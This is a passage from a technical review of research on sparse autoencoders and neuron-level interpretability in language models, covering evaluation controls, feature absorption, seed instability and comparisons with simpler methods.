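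Heap and colleagues used a score that takes less compute than the 2023 one. In the main task, called fuzzing, a language model is given a latent's description and text with some tokens marked, and predicts whether the marks are in the right places. The score is the chance that it ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. Heap and colleagues found that the random versions did worse in smaller models, such as Pythia-70M. Cunningham and colleagues used Pythia-70M as one of their two models, so the objection applies less clearly to the 2023 scores than to such scores on larger models.

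A random network can produce interpretable latents because text already has a sparse structure. Suppose the input to a layer is x = D·z, where the columns of D are feature directions and only a few entries of z are not zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

W·x = (W·D)·z

The directions change, but the same few entries of z remain active, so an autoencoder can still find them. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also saw signs that random MLPs make their inputs sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

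The simplest such entries are individual tokens. To see how many tokens each latent responds to, Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of its activity:

entropy = −Σ p(t) · log₂ p(t)

where p(t) is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token t. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four has an entropy of 2. In trained models entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random versions it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way.

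Replies in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* argued similarly that a latent active only on the word "file" is easy to describe and predict, so it scores well whether or not the model has learned anything. One commenter noted that the three examples from random networks in the paper's appendix were all of this kind. The thread also quotes a control from Anthropic's 2023 paper, in which an autoencoder trained on a one-layer model with random weights found many single-token latents, but the researchers could make little sense of the others.

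Heap and colleagues themselves write that autoencoders may well capture more from trained transformers than from random ones, but that average scores do not show it. The paper was first titled "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers", and its new title identifies the metrics as the problem.

### Recovery when the true features are known

In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, returned to artificial data with a harder version of the 2022 test. They used 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions, or 32 per dimension instead of two, with 20 active on average. The autoencoders had exactly 3,200 latents and aimed for 20 active ones. Korznikov and colleagues measured reconstruction by

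explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the data)

The tests covered four newer sparse autoencoder designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of the most active latents for each input, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka limit activity less strictly or organise the latents differently.

When all features were equally common, the three less strict designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. TopK found 99.9 per cent of the features, so the task was possible. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent.

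An autoencoder can do this because it has so many directions to choose from in so few dimensions that many different sets of 20 add up to nearly the same vector. In one respect, the percentages make the result look worse than it is, because the features the autoencoders found were mostly the most common ones. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 7 to 9 per cent of features account for 50 to 60 per cent of all the times a feature is active.

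The figures also depend heavily on how researchers make the artificial data. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 autoencoders on a different artificial dataset, in which features form hierarchies, and found average cosine similarities of 0.56 to 0.79 between latents and the true features they were paired with. The 7 to 9 per cent result still shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without recovering the true features, but it is not an estimate for language models.

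### Partly random autoencoders on real activations

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with three baselines in which part of the autoencoder stays random. The encoder and decoder are separate matrices, so researchers can train one without the other.

In the *frozen decoder*, the latents' directions stay fixed at random values, while the encoder learns when to activate them. In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the *frozen encoder*, the directions that determine when latents are active stay fixed at random values, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder are trained.

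Besides auto-interpretation, the comparison used two other common scores, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates, say, texts about one profession from other texts, and measures how accurately that latent alone classifies new texts. Random guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing copies the activations of selected latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts unchanged.

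The main experiments used layer 12 of Google's open model Gemma-2-2B and autoencoders with 73,728 latents. The best baseline nearly matched the fully trained autoencoder on every score: 0.87 against 0.90 for auto-interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But it was not the same baseline each time, as the figures for the BatchTopK design show:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
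|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder comes close to full training in probing but does badly in editing. Since the editing score is an average, an edit that changed nothing should get about 0.5, and its score of 0.554 is not much better. The gaps were larger in some other settings. In layer 19 of the same model, the fully trained JumpReLU autoencoder scored 0.813 in probing and the best baseline scored 0.736. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each autoencoder was run three times.

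Auto-interpretation and probing depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Two of the three baselines have a fully trained encoder, so their high scores show that these tests reveal little about the decoder's directions, but not that a random autoencoder would pass them. When the encoder was random, only about 30 per cent of the latents had an auto-interpretation score above 0.7, whereas the fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90.

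The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. Take a direction made of 0.8 times the random starting point r and 0.6 times a true feature f at right angles to it:

d = 0.8·r + 0.6·f

A soft-frozen latent must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, but it can still move substantially toward a feature. If the two directions are perpendicular, adding 0.8 times the starting direction to 0.6 times the feature's direction gives a vector of length 1, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and this vector stays within the limit. Its similarity with the feature is 0.6, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of matching a given feature closely, but a partial match could be enough to edit the model's answers. When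 they tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637, so their conclusion does not depend entirely on the looser limit.

### What a match implies

If an autoencoder scores about equally high whether or not it has learned the model's features, a high score is not evidence either way. Korznikov and colleagues therefore call their findings "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs".

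The two controls weaken the evidence that high-scoring latents are the model's features. The random transformers show that an interpretable latent may reflect the text rather than anything the model learned, and the partly random autoencoders show that a good score may depend little on the directions an autoencoder learned. The teams that ran these controls share no authors with the 2023 paper.

Cunningham and colleagues made the narrower claim that latents score higher than random directions, PCA and ICA. Neither team reran that comparison, so the claim stands as measured. The reason for the difference is less certain, because the latents were active much less often than the random directions, and sparsity alone may make activity easier to describe. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an average auto-interpretation score of 0.866 for neurons in a transformer that allows only a few to be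 active at once, compared with 0.667 in an ordinary transformer of the same width. Cunningham and colleagues had considered a related objection, that an autoencoder can respond to only part of a direction's range, and reported that this did not explain their result.

### Later checks

Small differences in these scores may be noise. Chanin ran the standard tests five times on the same autoencoder and calculated how far apart two single results must be to count as different. The threshold was 0.016 for auto-interpretation and 0.035 for probing with one latent. By that standard, the 0.03 gap in auto-interpretation between full training and the best baseline is probably real, but the 0.03 gap in probing may not be, although Chanin's thresholds come from a different autoencoder.

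On artificial data, Chanin found that autoencoders with better probing scores tended to recover the true features better, with a rank correlation of 0.70 when probing for single features with one latent. When the probe could use 16 latents, nearly every autoencoder scored above 0.99, so the scores couldn't distinguish good autoencoders from mediocre ones. Auto-interpretation can't be tested this way because artificial features have no meaning to describe.

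The scores carry some information. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found 4.5 times as many perfect auto-interpretation scores among latents that reappeared in nearly every new training run as among those that almost never did. But a latent can look coherent on its strongest examples and still be unreliable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, rephrased texts without changing their meaning and checked whether the same latents stayed active. In GPT-2, rare latents stayed active 64.5 per cent of the time when the autoencoder could use 32 latents per token and 49.7 per cent when it could use 128, even though the larger number improved reconstruction. Some of these latents may track wording or spelling, in which case rephrasing should change their activity.

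A more demanding test can separate trained latents from random directions. *SAE-Audit* (2026) used half of a set of clinical trial descriptions to choose the best latent for each of many attributes, then tested those latents on the other half. The average F1 was 0.399 for latents and 0.221 for random directions, and 58 attributes had a latent that scored above 0.5, compared with 19 for random directions. But predictions of whether a trial would be completed were only 1.8 percentage points more accurate with latents than with random directions, a difference within the margin of error.

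## Whether sparse autoencoder features are the model's own units

A sparse autoencoder latent can pick out a concept better than a random direction does and still not be part of the model's own computation. Three claims are easy to confuse: that some latents track real concepts, that latents are the basic units in which a model computes, and that sparse autoencoders do practical jobs better than simpler tools. Anthropic (2025) comes close to the second claim when it describes features as "interpretable building blocks that the model uses in its computations". Bricken and colleagues had conjectured in 2023 that a large enough dictionary might contain a model's true features.

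Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that such units should be unique, complete and atomic, meaning that there is only one correct list of them, the list is complete, and no unit breaks down into smaller ones. Lee Sharkey, a co-author, had worked on both the 2022 interim report and the 2023 paper, so this criticism came partly from the people who had introduced the method.

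### What changes with the random seed

If a model has a unique list of features, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. The two runs used the same eight billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

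Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose first paired each latent in one autoencoder with exactly one in the other, using an algorithm that maximizes the average cosine similarity between partners. They did this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

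The two autoencoders shared only 42 per cent of their latents. A larger pair, with about 131,000 latents each and trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. Training more autoencoders only slowly increased the proportion of latents with a counterpart in at least one other. Among nine autoencoders trained with different seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical Pythia autoencoder still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

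The share hardly changed when Paulo and Belrose matched each latent to its nearest neighbour, even if several latents had the same one. The result therefore depends little on one-to-one pairing, which can prevent a latent from being paired with its closest match.

The design of the autoencoder matters more, and these autoencoders used the TopK design. Autoencoders with ReLUs and a sparsity penalty, the 2023 design, shared more latents across seeds, and earlier studies of small ones trained on GPT-2 had found more than 90 per cent of latents in common. The low figures are therefore evidence against larger, newer autoencoders converging on one set of latents, and weaker evidence against the dictionaries that Cunningham and colleagues trained. Within the TopK design, overlap fell as the dictionary grew and as more latents were allowed to be active, and rose with longer training.

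A latent can be meaningful even if it has no counterpart in the other autoencoder. Shared latents had better descriptions on average, as Gerasimov and colleagues also found later, but the descriptions of some unshared latents scored well too. One unshared latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other autoencoder, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words. So one training run can find a real pattern that the next run misses. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features "truly used" by the model.

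### Bigger dictionaries and compound latents

Leask and colleagues varied the dictionary size instead of the seed. They trained eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. They then moved latents from one autoencoder to another, which they call stitching. If adding a latent from a larger autoencoder lowers the smaller one's reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller one lacked. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information the smaller one already had, and it should replace an old latent.

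Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the researchers used cosine similarity as a guide. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". Where it was active, the smaller autoencoder's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger one's was 0.29 higher. Small dictionaries therefore miss some features that larger ones capture.

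A larger dictionary doesn't simply add what was missing, however. It may also merge things that a smaller one keeps apart. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with shapes in three colours and three forms. Let b be the direction for "blue" and s the direction for "square", each of length 1 and at right angles, so that a blue square gives the activation b + s. An autoencoder can rebuild this from two latents, each with activity 1. It can also use one latent in the direction (b + s)/√2, with activity √2. Both reconstructions are perfect, but under the 2023 loss, with its penalty of α times the summed activities, they don't cost the same:

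| Dictionary | Latents needed | Active for a blue square | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per colour and per shape | 6 | 2 | 2.00 α |
| One latent per combination | 9 | 1 | 1.41 α |

An autoencoder with room for nine latents will prefer the combinations, even if the model itself handles colour and shape separately.

To see whether real latents are compounds of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" was trained to reconstruct each of the 49,152 latent directions from about four of its own 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein was split into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini was right 73 per cent of the time when picking the matching latent from five options, compared with 20 per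 cent for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size.

This is good evidence that many latents have readable internal structure, but weaker evidence about what the model does with them. The meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in the latents' directions, so its parts miss nearly half of what distinguishes the latents. A model might also treat Einstein as a single unit and still give him a direction close to those for other scientists and other Germans. At least for the two models studied, the experiments do rule out making the latents both complete and atomic simply by enlarging the dictionary, because completeness improved with size while atomicity got worse.

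### Absorption

In the blue square example, the autoencoder needs extra latents to merge features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that it can merge features without extra latents when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S".

The tidy solution has one latent for "starts with S" and one for "short", both active on the word "short". By the same arithmetic as before, the sparsity penalty is 2.00 α. The autoencoder can reduce this to 1.41 α by adding the S direction to the "short" latent and keeping the "starts with S" latent inactive on that word. The reconstruction is still perfect because "short" always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

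An experiment on artificial data with four features confirmed the mechanism. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with another, with everything else the same, the latent for the more general feature stopped responding whenever the latent for the specific one was active. The other two latents were unaffected.

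In Google's Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 of one layer 3 autoencoder looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It activates on most of these words but not on " short", even though the model can spell the word and a linear probe can still detect the S from the model's activations there. Latent 1085 activates instead, and the examples that activate it most are all forms of "short".

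Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of 6510's. But on " short" it is about five times as active as 6510 is on the words that activate it, so it adds roughly the same amount of S to the residual stream. Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the word's first letter and switched latents off one at a time. Switching off 1085 did far more damage than switching off any other. When they removed the S component from 1085's direction beforehand, switching it off had hardly any effect, so the latent that seems to mean "short" was also supplying the first letter.

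Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds trained by others, and found more of it in wider and sparser ones. They tested only first letters, where the right answer is always known, so their rates don't carry over to other concepts. Their measure also misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature. The practical danger is clearest when someone wants to use a latent as an alarm, because a latent for deception could look right on all its strongest examples but fail to activate on particular kinds of deception, and its description wouldn't reveal this.

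This form of feature absorption depends on the encoder and decoder having separate weights, because the general latent has to keep its direction while not activating on one word. Cunningham and colleagues used one matrix for both, so their latents could not have absorbed features in exactly this way.

Huang and colleagues describe another reason latents can be silent in TopK autoencoders: only a limited number can be active at once. When the text was rephrased, 94.1 per cent of the latents that had been just above the cutoff became inactive, compared with 0.6 per cent of those furthest above it. Changing the training objective made rare latents about nine percentage points more likely to stay active after rephrasing, so some of this unreliability can be fixed. Absorption is harder to remove because it lowers the autoencoder's training loss.

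Absorption undermines the claim about basic units more than the claim about concepts. Latent 6510 tracks a real property that the model uses, but it doesn't track it everywhere, and nobody would know this from its description.

### Comparisons with simpler tools

Even an imperfect set of units could be useful. If a few latents capture a concept, a classifier that uses only those latents should learn the concept from fewer examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball.

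For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues ran Gemma-2-9B on the examples, found the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and trained a simple linear classifier on those latents. They compared this approach with five standard methods applied directly to the model's activations. To do so, they simulated a practitioner who tries every available method, picks the one that does best on a validation set, and uses it on new data. They ran this simulation with and without the autoencoder classifiers among the available methods and compared the results.

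With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an autoencoder classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. A good starting set of concepts matters most when data is poor, so the team also cut the training examples to as few as two, made one class up to 19 times as common as the other, and flipped up to half of the labels. The autoencoders did not help on average in any of these conditions.

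Classifiers built on sparse autoencoder latents often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. In one task, a classifier trained to recognise the phrase "living room" in English sentences was tested on altered sentences in another language. One of its eight latents was described as responding to objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved the score by 0.024, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection is 1. So part of the problem was that the classifier had picked up latents that fitted the training examples by accident.

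Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, two of the paper's authors, had helped to develop sparse autoencoders, so hostility to the method can't explain the result. Earlier results were mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues list studies in which latents helped to remove a bias from a classifier, or to stop a model from writing a certain kind of code when labelled data was scarce. In other studies they list, latents were worse than simpler methods at removing dangerous biology knowledge from a model, and ordinary neurons separated geographical facts better than latents did. Most of the positive studies examined a single case in detail.

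Classification suits the competing methods, however, because someone has to know the concept in advance and label examples of it, which leaves little for an autoencoder to add. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it might show researchers something they weren't looking for. Kenny Peng and colleagues took this position in the title of a 2025 paper, "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts", which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites.

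This division of labour is reasonable, but it doesn't clearly favour autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues also used latents to find mislabelled data and accidental patterns that a classifier might exploit, but simple methods without an autoencoder achieved similar results.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) was the most ambitious attempt to treat learned features as working parts. It studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then in commercial use. Hoagy Cunningham, first author of the 2023 paper, was on the team.

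Their tool was the cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder learns to reproduce what an MLP computes, rather than to rebuild activations, and it also uses only a few active latents. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each latent drives later latents and the final answer on one prompt. In the best-known example, the model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, latents for Dallas drive latents for Texas, which combine with latents for "say a capital" to produce "Austin". The model seems to work out the state as an intermediate step, without writing it down.

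Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues later published replications and extensions from a collaboration of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. The method is now better tested, but this work is not independent confirmation because Anthropic researchers took part. A graph also describes a stand-in for the model. The transcoder reproduces the MLPs imperfectly, and whatever it misses goes into error terms that nobody can interpret.

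Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had long focused on decomposing models into interpretable components, but by the end of 2026 was giving more weight to work that could help safety within about 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. The reasons given are mostly about urgency, so the change is not in itself evidence against learned features.

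### A return to neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they believed neurons were too hard to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned that belief in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which also provided the independent check that the Dallas example had lacked.

They first asked how many units one needs to explain how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with subjects, as in "the parents are". They ranked the units by their estimated effect, kept the top ones and replaced all the others with their averages. They then measured how much of the behaviour was left:

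faithfulness = (F(selected units only) − F(no units)) / (F(whole model) − F(no units))

Here F is the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. A score of 1 means that the selected units account for all of the behaviour. The second check was to remove the selected units and keep the rest, which should destroy the behaviour.

About 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, which is about as few units as the autoencoders needed. Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders. First, some had used the MLP's output, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together, instead of the neurons' own activity. Circuits built from the neurons' activity were about 100 times smaller than those built from the MLP's output. The second reason was the method of estimating effects. The rest of the gap closed when they switched to RelP,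 a better method that treats the network's non-linear steps as fixed multipliers while tracing influence backwards. RelP also performed best among such methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, but that result is about how to rank units and doesn't show which units to use.

Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas example in a version of Llama trained for chat. They found 257 neurons with a large effect and picked out 23 whose descriptions made sense. These fell into the same six groups as in the Anthropic graph, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of another state. On most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

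Researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and still had to sort them into groups, which learned features partly do by themselves. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably full circuit has too many neurons for anyone to read easily. But two teams found the same steps in different models using different units. This supports the view that the intermediate step through Texas is real, and it weakens the case that either kind of unit is the one the model is built from.

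In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped to find some of the original examples of neurons that mix unrelated things, and now thinks the field misread them. The paper estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main function, and about 7 per cent have two related functions. By contrast, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability in 2023.

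Cammarata offers two explanations for the change. The first is that newer architectures produce more readable neurons. Hardly any neurons in the last layer of an old image-recognition network were readable, but with modern architectural improvements and the same size and training data, at least 99 per cent were. The second is that many neurons that appear to mix unrelated things developed in steps that explain the combination. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

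That example also shows why the 90 per cent figure is hard to test. If "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one job because a chain of associations links them, many odd collections could too. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the figure depends on what one counts as a single job.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer measurements from a Qwen model that sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs, known as experts. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activity on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Using written descriptions of the neurons, another model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is an easy contrast, though, and gives little information about a neuron's weaker activity.

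inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, keeping the same limit of a 2.9 per cent rise in loss. As models grow, they need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
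| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

Nobody could read 286,000 neurons for every token. This is consistent with Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons, because they explained only a choice between two verb forms, while the limit on loss covers everything that goes into a prediction. The post doesn't establish whether each neuron has one job, which its author plans to test next.

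Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a neuron to have one meaning. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a password-cracking program and for the fourth Gospel's author. These inputs seem unrelated, but the program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards outputting "John".

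Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled, though it could still contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another. They also found that a model's knowledge of a fact is usually spread over many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. Neurons can therefore respond to unrelated inputs, as observed in 2023, without being unreadable, as was concluded from that observation.

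In practice, neurons have much the same limits as latents. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons detect harmful text better than keyword searches do, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The selected neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. Neurons are already part of the model, so using them doesn't require training a dictionary, as using latents does.

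Neurons can't replace sparse autoencoders everywhere, because the residual stream, where Cunningham and colleagues mainly worked, has no neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that we should expect superposition in the residual stream rather than in MLP neurons, because the residual stream has much more need for compression and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. This prediction is based on toy models and general reasoning, not measurement. If it is right, the case for returning to neurons applies to the MLPs, and the residual stream still needs a method for finding directions.
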